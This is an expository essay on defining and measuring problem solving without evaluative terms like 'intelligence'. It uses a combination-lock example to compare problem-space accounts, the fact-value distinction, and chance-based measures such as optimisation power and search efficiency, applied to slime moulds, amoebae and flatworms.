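# Describing and measuring problem solving without calling it intelligence

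## The question and its basic terms

Two people watch a combination lock being opened. One says, "It opened the lock in 17 tries." The other says, "It was clever." Anyone with a recording can check the number, which would be 17 whether the solver was a burglar, a child, a crow or a machine. The second remark is probably based on the 17 tries, but it adds a favourable opinion of the solver that a recording can't settle in the same way. A listener could accept the count without sharing that opinion.

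Problem solving is the activity of reaching a goal without already having a way to get there. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for more than a century, and computer scientists have written programs that do it since the 1950s. People in both fields often use the word "intelligence", usually to rate a system as well as to describe it. It is an open question whether researchers can define and measure problem solving as an empirical property, like a count, without using that word or rating the system.

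### Problems and problem spaces

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker gave a classic definition of a problem in a monograph published in English in 1945. He wrote that a problem arises when a living creature has a goal but does not know how to reach it. Both conditions are necessary. Someone who already has the code to a lock can open it on the first try without solving a problem. The result alone therefore cannot show that problem solving took place, and one also has to know what the solver started with. Duncker's restriction to living creatures is easier to drop, provided that the goal is written into the description of the problem and the solver does not have to want it.

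Psychologists once disputed whether problem solving, defined as finding a solution to an unfamiliar problem more effectively than random action would, happens at all. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, recalls that the behaviourists traced every action to past associations. On their view, an animal in an unfamiliar situation could only act at random, like the cats that Edward Thorndike shut in boxes and left to claw their way out, so problem solving in this sense could not be a real process. The Gestalt psychologists replied with cases in which people and animals failed at first and then arrived at a solution without trial and error. Ohlsson doubts that experiments could ever have settled the dispute. The definition is still descriptive, because applying it means comparing a solver with chance, not judging whether the solver deserves credit.

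In *Human Problem Solving*, an account of their theory as it stood in 1970, the artificial intelligence pioneers Simon and Newell describe problem solving in terms of things that can be counted. In their sense, a problem has a starting situation, a set of permitted moves and a goal condition, and solving it means searching through the states that the moves connect. The problem space consists of all the states the problem can be in and the moves between them.

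The lock has three wheels with ten digits each, so it has 1,000 settings, from 000 to 999, and exactly one of them opens it. A state is a setting of the wheels with the shackle either closed or open. The permitted moves are turning a wheel and pulling the shackle, and a try is choosing a setting and pulling once. At the start, the lock is closed and the solver does not know the code. The goal condition is an open shackle. This is a stated goal, meaning that it is part of the problem's description and does not imply that opening the lock would be good.

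Simon and Newell themselves used "problem space" only for the way a particular solver represents the task. They called an all-knowing observer's description of the task the "task environment". After sixteen failed attempts, the lock has changed very little, but a solver who remembers them has 984 settings left to consider, while one who forgets them still has 1,000. A solver who is convinced that the owner chose three equal digits has only ten, and will never open the lock if the hunch is wrong. Ohlsson complains that researchers now use "problem space" loosely, to mean little more than "context". The observer's description is the one that suits measurement, because a tester can write down all the states and moves before any solver begins.

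A count of tries means little without a description of the problem. Simon and Newell remark that combination safes are secure because nobody can find a particular point in a fully random space except by exhaustive search. They add that skilled safecrackers know real safes are often not fully random. If each wheel of a lock clicks at the right digit, the solver can settle the wheels one at a time, listening to at most thirty positions. Seventeen tries therefore mean something quite different on this lock than on a silent one.

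The size of the space does not determine how hard a problem is, either. In one of Simon and Newell's puzzles, the solver replaces letters with digits so that DONALD plus GERALD makes ROBERT, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the remaining digits, and testing five a minute would take about a month. Many people finish in ten minutes, because each column they complete narrows the options for the others. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, has a much smaller space. With four discs it has only 81 arrangements, yet adults still have to work at it. With five it has 243, and most people find it very difficult.

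Simon and Newell give a good reason to count searching a problem space as problem solving, against critics who hold that the real work is over once the solver has the space. Somebody who has just solved one chess problem already has the space for the next, but does not find the next one trivial. Simon and Newell do concede that their theory explains little about how people construct a space, which is a large concession. Their example is a tennis club with 109 entrants that wants to arrange a knockout tournament with as few matches as possible. A solver could search through possible draws, or could notice that every match eliminates one player, so any draw takes 108 matches. Someone who notices this does not search at all, so counting their tries would not show how they solved the problem.

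### Describing, evaluating and doing both

A descriptive statement is about how things are, and an evaluative statement is about how good they are or how they ought to be. Philosophers have found this distinction easier to illustrate than to define. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes "square", "gold" and "wombat" among its examples of descriptive terms, and "good", "bad" and "ought" among its evaluative ones. The entry offers little more than a long list as a neutral way to tell the two kinds apart, and it accepts that the boundary may be vague.

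Many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max calls Jane courageous, which evaluates her positively and also describes her as willing to face risk. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He held that they are guided by the world, because whether they apply depends on how things are, and that they guide action, because someone who applies them typically has a reason to do something. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison. Almost any sort of act can be bad, but an act can only be selfish if the agent puts herself before others to some degree. Philosophers also give examples from outside morals, including "wise", "shrewd", "gullible" and "open-minded".

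Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, count "intelligent" as a thick term because people use it both to praise someone and to make factual claims about their abilities. They mean the sense in which one pupil can be more intelligent than another, and set aside the sense in which an astronomer asks whether there is intelligent life on other planets. One of their parallels is "health." A doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the state of the patient's body and also rates that state as desirable.

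Philosophers disagree about whether evaluation is part of what a thick word means or only something speakers usually convey by using it. If it is only conveyed, a speaker could cancel the praise by saying so. Some also argue, as part of the case against value-free measures, that nobody can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of such a concept. A researcher who gives up the word "intelligent" can leave these questions unsettled, unless "problem solving" is also thick. There is some reason to suspect that it is. "Good at opening locks" resembles "a good knife", which ascribes goodness in one described respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute over whether such phrases work as thick concepts do. Reporting a count is attractive because a phrase like "opened the lock in 17 tries" does not contain the word "good".

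Curry (2021) describes the evaluation more exactly in *Street Smarts*. He argues that when people call someone smart, they claim that the person is comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks worth solving. His most telling example is a study by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya. More than 95 per cent of the children there suffer from parasite-borne illnesses, and they treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. Sternberg and Grigorenko tested how well the children knew and could apply these remedies, and gave them standard mental tests. Skill with remedies was uncorrelated with abstract reasoning and negatively correlated with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of the school. Many families in the village do not much value western schooling, and some people refuse to take bookish children as apprentices.

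So a schoolteacher in Chicago and a craftsman in Usenge could agree on every child's score and still disagree about which child is cleverer. Curry is writing about everyday speech, and psychologists can define intelligence more narrowly. But he finds that most theorists keep the core of the everyday meaning, a capacity to solve problems comparatively successfully. Someone still has to decide which problems count and what counts as success.

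### Performance, capacity and construct validity

A performance is what a system did on a given problem, such as opening a three-digit lock in seventeen tries. A capacity is what the system would do over a range of problems and conditions, most of which nobody has observed. A performance can be a poor guide to capacity. A solver that starts at 000 and counts upwards opens the lock on the seventeenth try if the code is 016, but needs a thousand tries if the code is 999. Somebody who knows only that the lock opened on the seventeenth try cannot tell this solver from one that listened for clicks or guessed the code from the owner's habits.

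Simon and Newell give a more general reason for caution. The better a system adapts to its tasks, the more its behaviour reflects the tasks and the less it reveals about the system. People who solve the DONALD puzzle fill in the letters in roughly the same order, largely because the columns of the sum favour that order. A system's capacities and their limits show only when a task pushes the system to those limits, so a test made up only of easy tasks reveals little about the system.

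Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist who studies behaviour and genetics, takes this doubt further on the site Genetics and Human Agency. He suggests that people who speak of cognitive capacity may mean only cognitive functioning, with nothing in particular behind it. If so, he thinks, the study of intelligence becomes much less interesting and important. The history of IQ scores shows why the distinction between capacity and functioning matters. Average scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, but Curry, following the researcher James Flynn, denies that people are therefore simply smarter than their grandparents, who had honed their minds for different problems. Performance did rise, but it would take further evidence to establish which capacity rose with it, if any single one did.

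Such evidence has to establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. If a tester uses ten combination locks and reports only a "score on these ten locks", there is almost nothing to dispute. A claim about "skill at opening combination locks" must also be true of other combination locks, and a claim about "problem-solving capacity" must be true of problems that don't involve locks. A claim about "intelligence" needs at least as much evidence as one about problem-solving capacity, and the word also expresses praise.

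Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li distinguish several ways to check a claim of this sort. A measure can give consistent results on similar material, fit a coherent theory of the property, agree with other accepted measures, predict related outcomes, or carry over from the laboratory to ordinary life. A measure that passes one check may fail another. Solvers might rank in the same order on the ten locks every week, for example, and their ranks might still be useless for predicting who can repair a pump. A researcher who settles on prediction also has to choose what to predict. Arthur Jensen, a prominent IQ researcher, chose performance in a "larger, more important sphere of activity", but timing people on a task cannot show which activities are important.

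### Three questions, and where the label slips in

Whether problem solving can be described and measured without praising it involves three questions: whether anyone can define it without an evaluation, whether anyone can measure it without one, and whether either the definition or the measure needs the word "intelligence". The answers may differ. The description of the lock contains no evaluation, at least on its face, but whoever builds a test has to choose which problems to include, and may prefer locks to, say, quarrels between neighbours for evaluative reasons.

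Simon and Newell offer a useful precedent for avoiding the word "intelligence". They sum up their theory in four propositions about information processing, task environments and problem spaces, none of which uses the word. *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, by a cognitive scientist who writes as luccogzest, draws a comparison with biology, which advanced through theories of metabolism, heredity and evolution and not mainly through debate about the meaning of "life". That is a fair reason not to start from the word "intelligence", but a mature theory might still have a use for it. The same essay later characterises "human-like intelligence" within a theory of autonomous agents.

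A researcher who never writes the word "intelligence" can still introduce the idea through the choice of tasks. Simon and Newell looked for problems that humans find difficult, and tested their theory in detail on chess, proofs in logic and letter arithmetic. Critics complained that all three were highly structured symbolic tasks. Nobody chose soothing a baby or finding water, presumably because chess and logic seemed to require intelligence and the others did not. Each result from such tasks can be entirely descriptive even though the choice of tasks reflects a judgement about which abilities count.

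People can also apply the label after a test, when they interpret the score as a measure of intelligence. IQ scores correlate strongly with education, income and job complexity, and Curry observes that this has convinced many people that the tests must measure intelligence directly. The correlations support predictions about schooling, pay and work. Calling whatever predicts these outcomes "intelligence" adds a claim about its nature, and usually expresses some admiration.

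There are three competing views on how to define and measure problem solving. The first is that a person can state a goal without endorsing it, so defining and measuring problem solving requires no more approval than counting tries does. The second is that the measure always depends on values, because people must choose the problems, the standard of success and the kind of validity that matters. The third is that how a solver reaches the goal matters as well as the result. On this view, a solver that tried every code from 000 to 016 and one that worked the code out did different things, even though both took 17 tries.

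## The view that a goal can be stated without being endorsed

A householder and a burglar want different things from a lock, yet they can agree on how many tries the burglar needed to open it. The view that people can state a goal without endorsing it starts from cases like this one. Its strongest form is a short argument, given here with the three-wheel lock as the example:

1. Fix the states, the permitted moves with their costs, and the goal condition. For the lock, each pull costs one try and the goal condition is an open shackle.
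2. Once these three things are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether a solver reaches the goal, and how many tries that takes.
3. No step so far says that an open shackle is good, and the count would be the same if it were bad.
4. So a tester can measure how often, and at what cost, a solver reaches a goal without approving of the goal.

Most people disapprove of burglary, so a burglar is a good test of whether counting the tries someone needs to open a lock implies approval of the goal. If it did, the count should change when the tester learns why he wants the lock open, but it stays at 17 whether he is robbing the house or letting in a tenant who forgot the code. People can even approve less of a more skilled burglar, because the fewer tries he needs, the worse for the householder. A lock manufacturer that hires a former burglar to test new models needs a count that isn't adjusted for his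 character.

### Nagel, Quine and stated ends

Critics of this argument will probably attack step 3 by claiming that descriptions of purposeful behaviour carry values that cannot be removed. Ernest Nagel argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that a general version of this objection confuses two kinds of value judgement. He distinguished characterising judgements, which estimate how far a recognised condition is present in a given case, from appraising judgements, which express approval or disapproval.

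His example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and is less able to keep its temperature constant. A physiologist must use judgement to decide whether an animal is anaemic, because the normal number varies with age and altitude. But the physiologist can make that judgement without deploring the animal's condition, even though nobody can consistently deplore the anaemia without first judging that the animal has it.

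Nagel concedes that "cruel" and "mercenary" normally express disapproval, and that a physicist who calls a pump inefficient or a clock inaccurate is expressing some too. He claims only that people can in principle separate the description from the disapproval, however awkward the result. In the pump's case it isn't awkward, because the physicist can replace "inefficient" with a percentage, which expresses no disapproval.

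One critic he quotes argued that a strictly factual account of a concentration camp, which never called anything cruel, would read as bitter satire. This is a fair point about what a full account should include. But a count of a burglar's tries is only a partial account of the burglary, and leaving out the victim doesn't make the count false.

I would put more weight on a different weakness, in the word "normal".

 

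Physiologists presumably set the cutoff where they do because animals below it fare badly, so an appraisal may have helped set the standard even if applying it requires none. The burglar's count has no cutoff, but the same difficulty would arise if somebody sorted burglars into skilled and unskilled.

Nagel wrote at a time when many philosophers held that value judgements express feelings or issue commands rather than state facts. Franco examines whether that period's arguments for value-neutral science, including Nagel's, depend on this doctrine. The distinction between characterising and appraising does not seem to, since someone who thinks it is a fact that burglary is wrong can still distinguish that fact from the number of tries.

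People also care about means, and some critics concluded that even a statement about how to reach a goal must contain values. Nagel replied with the example of a man who needs a car and can borrow the money from a bank or from friends. He dislikes owing his friends favours, so his values determine which loan he takes, but they do not affect whether either loan would get him the car. In the same way, a burglar can open a lock by finding the code or by drilling through it, and both methods meet the goal condition. A tester who cares about the state of the lock can add "undamaged" to the goal or remove drilling from the permitted moves. To combine time and damage in a single score, somebody must also decide how many minutes a ruined lock is worth, which Nagel's reply does not settle.

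W. V. Quine used a similar argument about knowledge. His critics complained that a science of how people form beliefs could not establish how they ought to form them. In his 1986 reply to the philosopher Morton White, Quine compared the norms of inquiry to engineering, where the normative "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed", meaning when the goal is stated. With its goal stated, the instruction "ignore soothsayers" becomes "people who want true beliefs about the future should ignore soothsayers", which anyone can test by checking how often soothsayers are right.

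Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, defends part of this view, arguing that how good a means is for an end depends only on causes, whether or not anybody has that end. A hammer would be a bad aerofoil even if nobody ever tried to fly one. Wrenn still classes such sentences as normative, in a conditional sense, while Quine says they become descriptive. The disagreement matters little to a tester, who can report the hammer's lift and drag and leave out "bad".

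Wrenn also identifies a limit to the argument. Suppose that having company improves both a dinner and a dose of heroin. Then people who want to get the most from either should have it with friends. The two pieces of advice have the same form and rest on the same kind of evidence. Only the dinner is a goal worth having, but the evidence about company doesn't show that. Wrenn counts this against Quine, who wanted engineering to supply all the norms that a theory of knowledge needs. The same limit is an advantage for measuring problem solving, because it means that researchers can measure a burglar's skill without implying that burglary is worthwhile.

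Newell and Simon wrote the same idea into a definition in 1976. In a passage quoted in Frasca-Spada's *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, they measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" despite the difficulties of its environment. Nick Bostrom's later definition, skill in means-ends reasoning, is similar. Frasca-Spada likes the definition's breadth, which allows even moths that eat holes in a fine Kashmiri embroidery to count as intelligent. But she finds it rather too quantitative, and thinks it seems to leave out things that belong under intelligence, such as the embroidery itself. Much of her unease seems to come from the word "intelligence". Someone who reports that moths are efficient at finding wool is not claiming to cover everything that people admire in an embroiderer.

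### Psychologists on doing without norms

Psychologists who study reasoning have had a version of this dispute about their own experiments. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, urged their colleagues to give up "normativism", the belief that human thinking ought to conform to a formal system such as logic or probability theory.

In Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, a participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The logically correct choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Wason concluded that people were being irrational. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater later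 treated the task as one of choosing the most informative cards, and by that standard the popular choice can be reasonable.

Elqayam and Evans call the choice between competing standards the arbitration problem. They argue that experiments cannot settle it, because evidence of what people do does not show what they ought to do. Memory researchers rarely face this problem, because a participant who claims to recognise a word they were not shown earlier has made an error by any standard.

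A psychologist who writes down each goal can report whether a choice meets it without saying which task people should have been doing. One goal is to "turn over exactly the cards that could break the rule", and another is to "turn over the cards that are most informative about the rule". A choice of A and 4 fails to meet the first goal and may meet the second.

This fits Elqayam and Evans's distinction between evaluative and directive uses of words like "ought". "Poverty should not exist" is evaluative, while "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" is directive, and its truth depends on where the driver is going. They want to keep the evaluative use out of psychology but don't object to the directive use, which is close to Quine's engineering.

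One commentary, *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), welcomes their aim but objects that reasoning is a competence and that competence is itself a normative concept. The objection also applies to problem solving, because solving a problem is a kind of success. It is easy to answer for a lock, because success means that the shackle is open, and judging that it is open is characterising in Nagel's sense. This answer is less convincing for problems whose goal nobody can write down without words like "sound" or "reasonable". Proponents of the first view should probably exclude those problems, or at least set them aside until somebody finds a better description of them.

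Chater (2011), whose work with Oaksford was one of the two programmes criticised, denied having derived any "ought" from an "is". He replied that the purpose of comparing people with a formal standard is to explain how they actually reason. If he is right, a formal standard can be part of a description, and a tester of problem solving needs it only for that.

Nickerson (2011) argued that normative theories help researchers to understand thinking as well as to improve it, and Fessler (2011) warned that a broad ban on them would deprive the field of important research. Neither point counts against the numbered argument. A tester may well want to know what a perfect solver would do. On a silent lock with a random code, a solver that never repeats a setting needs 500.5 tries on average, which is the best possible average. That figure is a standard of perfection, but it is also just arithmetic.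 Crupi and Girotto (2014), in *From is to ought, and back*, say that normative concerns have helped reasoning research progress. They may be right about what leads psychologists to good experiments, but the motive for running an experiment need not appear in its result.

*The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* (2014) gives a harder reply. It holds that pure description is unattainable, because describing what participants are doing requires considering their reasoning goals, and those goals create normative demands. The claim about demands seems to rely on the ambiguity between directing and evaluating. But the claim about goals is important, because the solver's goal may differ from the stated one. Someone who chooses A and 4 may have failed Wason's problem by solving a different one. That failure is real, but it shows little about whether the person could have solved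 the problem if they had understood it as Wason did.

### Whose goal is it?

Wason's participants had goals of some kind. Other systems reach what look like solutions even though nobody gave them a task and, as far as anyone knows, they want nothing.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth reported an experiment with the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism that can spread over many centimetres. They put pieces of it in a small maze, let them merge into one organism that filled the corridors, and then placed food at two points. The organism withdrew from the dead ends, and after about eight hours it had typically kept one thick tube joining the two food sources along the shortest route. It favoured a path of 33 millimetres over one of 41, but showed no clear preference between paths of 44 and 45. The researchers attributed this to rhythmic contractions,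 which quicken near food and send waves through the organism, so that tubes lying along the waves thicken and others wither. They also described the result as a primitive form of intelligence.

István Lagzi and colleagues got a similar result in 2010 without an organism. They filled a maze with an alkaline solution and put a block of gel soaked in acid at the exit. Acid spreading from the gel made the solution more acidic towards the exit. A droplet of oil containing a fatty acid then travelled from the entrance to the gel by the shortest route. The difference in acidity made the surface tension uneven around the droplet, which moved it.

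Water running downhill is the limiting case. It often reaches the sea, over complicated ground, and hardly anyone would call that problem solving.

**The observer stipulates the goal.** On this view, the tester doesn't need to find a goal inside the droplet. The tester writes "the droplet touches the gel" and times how long that takes, just as an engineer can measure how well a hammer works as an aerofoil. The concept of problem solving remains wholly descriptive, but it also becomes very broad, because a tester can write "the water reaches the sea" or "the stone stays where it is" and report complete success.

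Two precautions make the answer less permissive. The tester has to state the goal before the run, because somebody can always choose a goal afterwards that fits any sequence of thirty coin tosses. The tester also has to compare the system with a random mover that has the same permitted moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, require this comparison for their measure of search efficiency, which is based on the resources each one uses. If water may only move downhill, then on a plain slope a random mover reaches the bottom too, and the water has no advantage. If the tester also permits uphill moves, the water looks like an excellent solver, but its score then depends heavily on the tester's list of moves. The tester can choose that list without praising the system, but readers need to know what is on it to interpret the score.

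Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess computer cannot follow its circuits, so they predict its moves by assuming that it will try to win. For Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that this strategy reliably predicts its behavior.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, restates this as a test of compression. Stating a system's goal and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens by more than the length of that statement, and no description that omits the goal should do better. We don't need to ascribe a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" already describes its behavior. Ascribing a goal is useful when an observer cannot predict a system's intermediate steps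 but can predict a narrow final outcome, even after disturbances.

Water fails this test. "It runs downhill and collects in hollows" is short and correctly predicts that water will stay in a hollow even when there is lower ground beyond the ridge. "It is trying to reach the sea" does not predict this. The droplet also fails, because "it moves towards greater acidity" predicts its path without mentioning the exit. The slime mould is a less clear case. "It joins food by a short tube" is brief and applies to mazes that nobody has tried, while an account of the contractions is longer but explains more, including how the tube forms.

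A drawback of the compression test is that its answer depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as a set of moving parts, without needing to mention goals. For that observer, the burglar would have no goal either. In the discussion below the post, one participant suggested that checkers no longer requires any optimisation, because a program can now play it provably correctly. Another objected that a known solution may still have taken optimisation to produce. The objection seems right, so the test seems better at showing when talk of goals is useful than at showing which systems have them. The test is still descriptive, because it measures how much a statement shortens a particular observer's predictions, which is a fact about the statement and the observer.

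Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, propose a more practical version. They ask whether rewiring a system, resetting its target, training it with rewards, or giving it reasons works best. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe flatworms in which a stable electrical pattern determines how many heads a worm will regrow after an injury. Experimenters can rewrite the pattern, and it need not match the worm's current number of heads. This is good evidence that the worm contains a target. The droplet has no comparable target to reset, and experimenters can only change the acid around it. A thermostat does pass this test, because its target can be reset with a dial. Readers who find this absurd probably expect a goal to be more than something that helps predict behavior.

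In Dennett's version, the observer works out what a system ought to believe and want, given its situation. Elqayam and Evans place Dennett among those who accept a standard of rationality in advance of the evidence. If "ought" means only "would need to, in order to reach the goal", it is harmless, as in the roundabout example. Deciding which desires a system ought to have goes beyond that harmless sense, unless some fact about the system settles the question.

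For living things, survival might be the fact that fixes the goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat problem spaces as defined by the observer, but they say that the ranking of states within a space reflects the system's "intrinsic goals or viability criteria". In organisms, this usually means a proxy for fitness, such as steady internal conditions, a completed body part or reproductive success. On this view, the slime mould has a problem to solve and the droplet does not, because a short tube helps the slime mould feed.

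A statement about a goal can be descriptive. Elqayam and Evans point out that natural selection was under no obligation to produce hearts that pump blood, any more than apples are obliged to fall. An anthropologist whom Nagel quotes listed survival among the subjects on which an investigator cannot avoid calling outcomes good or bad. The anaemia example counts against this. A parasitologist, similarly, can report that a tapeworm is thriving without approving of it.

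But survival is too narrow to supply the goals of most problems that researchers study. It doesn't supply the goal of a chess program, or of a person assigning digits to letters so that DONALD plus GERALD equals ROBERT. Even among organisms, it can leave the goal undecided. Pacific salmon die after spawning, so they do well at reproducing but badly at staying alive. A biologist who wants to score how well a salmon does must stipulate which of these goals counts.

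A tester needs only a stipulated goal to report how quickly the droplet reached the acid. The claim that the droplet was trying to get there goes further, and Lagzi's experiment gives no reason to believe it, because the acidity gradient accounts for all of the droplet's movement.

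## Measures that compare a solver with chance

A tester who has stated a goal can report that a burglar opened a three-digit lock in 17 tries, but that number is hard to compare with results on other problems. Seventeen moves would be close to the minimum of 15 for the Tower of Hanoi with four discs, but five discs require at least 31. Testers can put such results on a common scale by working out how a random solver would have done on the same problem. Yudkowsky's optimisation power makes this comparison using probabilities, and Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency makes it using the resources used to solve the problem.

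### Optimisation power

The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure over the outcomes, which gives each of them a weight. In the simplest case they all count equally, and there are three steps:

1. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the solver achieved.
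2. Divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the probability that a random pick would do at least as well.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability. The result is the optimisation power in bits.

Someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a random pick would do at least as well two times in eight. Each additional bit means a random pick is half as likely to do as well.

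For the lock, an outcome is the setting at which the solver stops, and the setting that opens the lock ranks above the 999 that don't. Opening the lock scores log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. A burglar who needed 17 tries, a locksmith who needed three and a child who tried all thousand settings get the same score, because only the final setting counts. A solver who gives up scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good as a closed lock.

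The score also depends on how the tester ranks the settings. If the tester ranks them by the number of correct digits, a solver who stops with two wheels right scores 5.2 bits, because 28 settings have at least two correct digits. The same solver would score zero if the tester ranked the settings only as open or closed. Yudkowsky ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences, but the arithmetic is the same for a tester's ranking.

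*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the definition using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the solver does not act or takes some default action. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the solver achieved. This version can also be averaged over attempts, so a safecracker who opens the lock half the time scores 5 bits on average.

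The same actions by the burglar can also get different scores depending on the choice of default, a choice that is hidden in the simple count. If the default is a single random pull, opening the lock scores 10 bits. If the default is a random guesser who gets 17 different settings, the chance of success is 17 in 1,000 and the score drops to 5.9 bits. If the default is that nobody touches the lock, the chance is zero and the score is infinite.

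Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that something was optimising, since the outcome would be surprising otherwise. A commenter on his post compared this to a familiar mistake with p-values. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. The commenter is right, because the inference also needs an estimate of what an optimiser would have done. The score still accurately describes how improbable the outcome was by chance.

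### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin use Simon and Newell's states and moves, give each move a cost, and add constraints, an evaluation function and a horizon. The constraints rule out physically impossible moves. The evaluation function gives each state a number for how good it is by the system's own standards, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead the system typically considers. For the lock, an open shackle could have the value 1 and a closed one 0, and the horizon might be a single try.

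Search efficiency compares a system's average cost of reaching the goal with the average cost of reaching it by a random walk through the permitted moves. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the random walk's cost to the system's cost. A system that matches chance scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. A system scores 1 if its cost is a tenth of the random walk's, and 2 if it is a hundredth. The formula has no separate term for the horizon.

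For the lock whose wheels click, each setting the solver tests, by pulling or by listening, counts as one try. A listener is equally likely to find the right digit at any of the ten positions on a wheel, so it needs 5.5 tries per wheel on average, or 16.5 for all three. A guesser who forgets earlier guesses and may repeat them needs 1,000 tries on average, while one who never repeats a setting needs 500.5. The table compares four solvers, all of whom keep going until the lock opens.

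| Solver | Average tries | Optimisation power (one random pull as default) | Search efficiency, against guessing with repeats | Search efficiency, against guessing without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the code | 1 | 10 bits | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Listens for clicks | 16.5 | 10 bits | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Counts up from 000 | 500.5 | 10 bits | 0.3 | 0 |
| Guesses with repeats | 1,000 | 10 bits | 0 | −0.3 |

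The random walk in the definition differs slightly from both guessers. On this lock, a random walker would turn one wheel by one digit before each pull. It would need about 1,380 tries on average because it would keep returning to settings it had already tried. Compared with this walker, the listener's score rises to 1.9.

The top row of the table shows a difficulty with using search efficiency to measure problem solving. Somebody who already has the code gets the highest score, even though they have no problem to solve by Duncker's definition. The formula has no term for what a solver knew at the start.

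Unlike optimisation power, search efficiency does at least distinguish the listener from the solver who counts up from 000. It also uses the average number of tries, so a single opening in 17 tries does not determine it.

Much of the difference between search efficiency and optimisation power comes from how many tries the random solver gets. One unit of search efficiency is about 3.3 bits, so the listener's 1.8 is about 5.9 bits. The listener's optimisation power was the same when the random solver also had 17 tries.

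Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that search efficiencies add up across the stages of a problem if the stages are independent and their cost ratios multiply. The clicking lock does not meet that condition. On a single wheel, the listener needs 5.5 tries and a guesser with repeats needs 10, so the efficiency is 0.26. Adding the efficiencies of three wheels gives 0.78, well short of the 1.8 for the whole lock. Most of the listener's advantage comes from treating the lock as three small problems, and a tester who scored the wheels separately would miss that part.

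### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply their formula to two organisms. The first is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. In their example, the cell must travel about ten times its own length, or 100 micrometres, to reach food.

The random baseline comes from the measured movements of single cells, which spread at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 250 to 333 minutes, or about 17,500 seconds. A cell that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds. The ratio of the two times is between 150 and 200, so the search efficiency is between 2.18 and 2.30.

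They point out that another common formula for the random walk has a 2 in the denominator, which halves the random time and lowers the score to between 1.88 and 2.00. They reasonably call this a small change. A more serious problem is that the formula with the 2 holds only if something keeps the cell from wandering off, such as a wall behind it or food on both sides. On an open line, a random walker is certain to reach the food eventually, but the average time is infinite because a few walks go very far the wrong way. The amoeba's score would then be infinite too, so a finite score depends on an assumption about where the cell can go.

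The second organism is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. When experimenters kept worms in barium chloride, which interferes with the channels that carry ions across cell membranes, about 83 per cent of them lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so it was not a permanent genetic change. In the new heads, the levels of about 2,700 of 138,026 gene transcripts had changed.

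To compare this with chance, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of the 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. They let 100,000 stem cells each try a new combination every 30 hours, which is roughly how long one of these cells takes to divide. Going through every combination once would take about 1.9 × 10^20 years, or 6 × 10^27 seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, and the logarithm of the ratio is about 21. (One sentence in the paper calls this a ten-billion-fold saving, which must be a slip, since the ratio is about 10^21.)

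The figure of ten genes is an assumption, and almost the whole score depends on it. Only the row for ten genes below comes from Chis-Ciure and Levin. The other rows use the same arithmetic with different numbers of genes.

| Genes that must change | Time for the random search | Search efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^20 years | 21 |
| 20 | 5.6 × 10^42 years | 44 |

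If two genes are enough, the worms did barely better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin call ten a very conservative figure, because so many more transcripts changed. But many of those changes may result from growing a new head in barium, and may not help make the head tolerant. Chis-Ciure and Levin also cite evidence that blocking one kind of ion channel, TRPM, removes the acquired tolerance. This suggests that some genes matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

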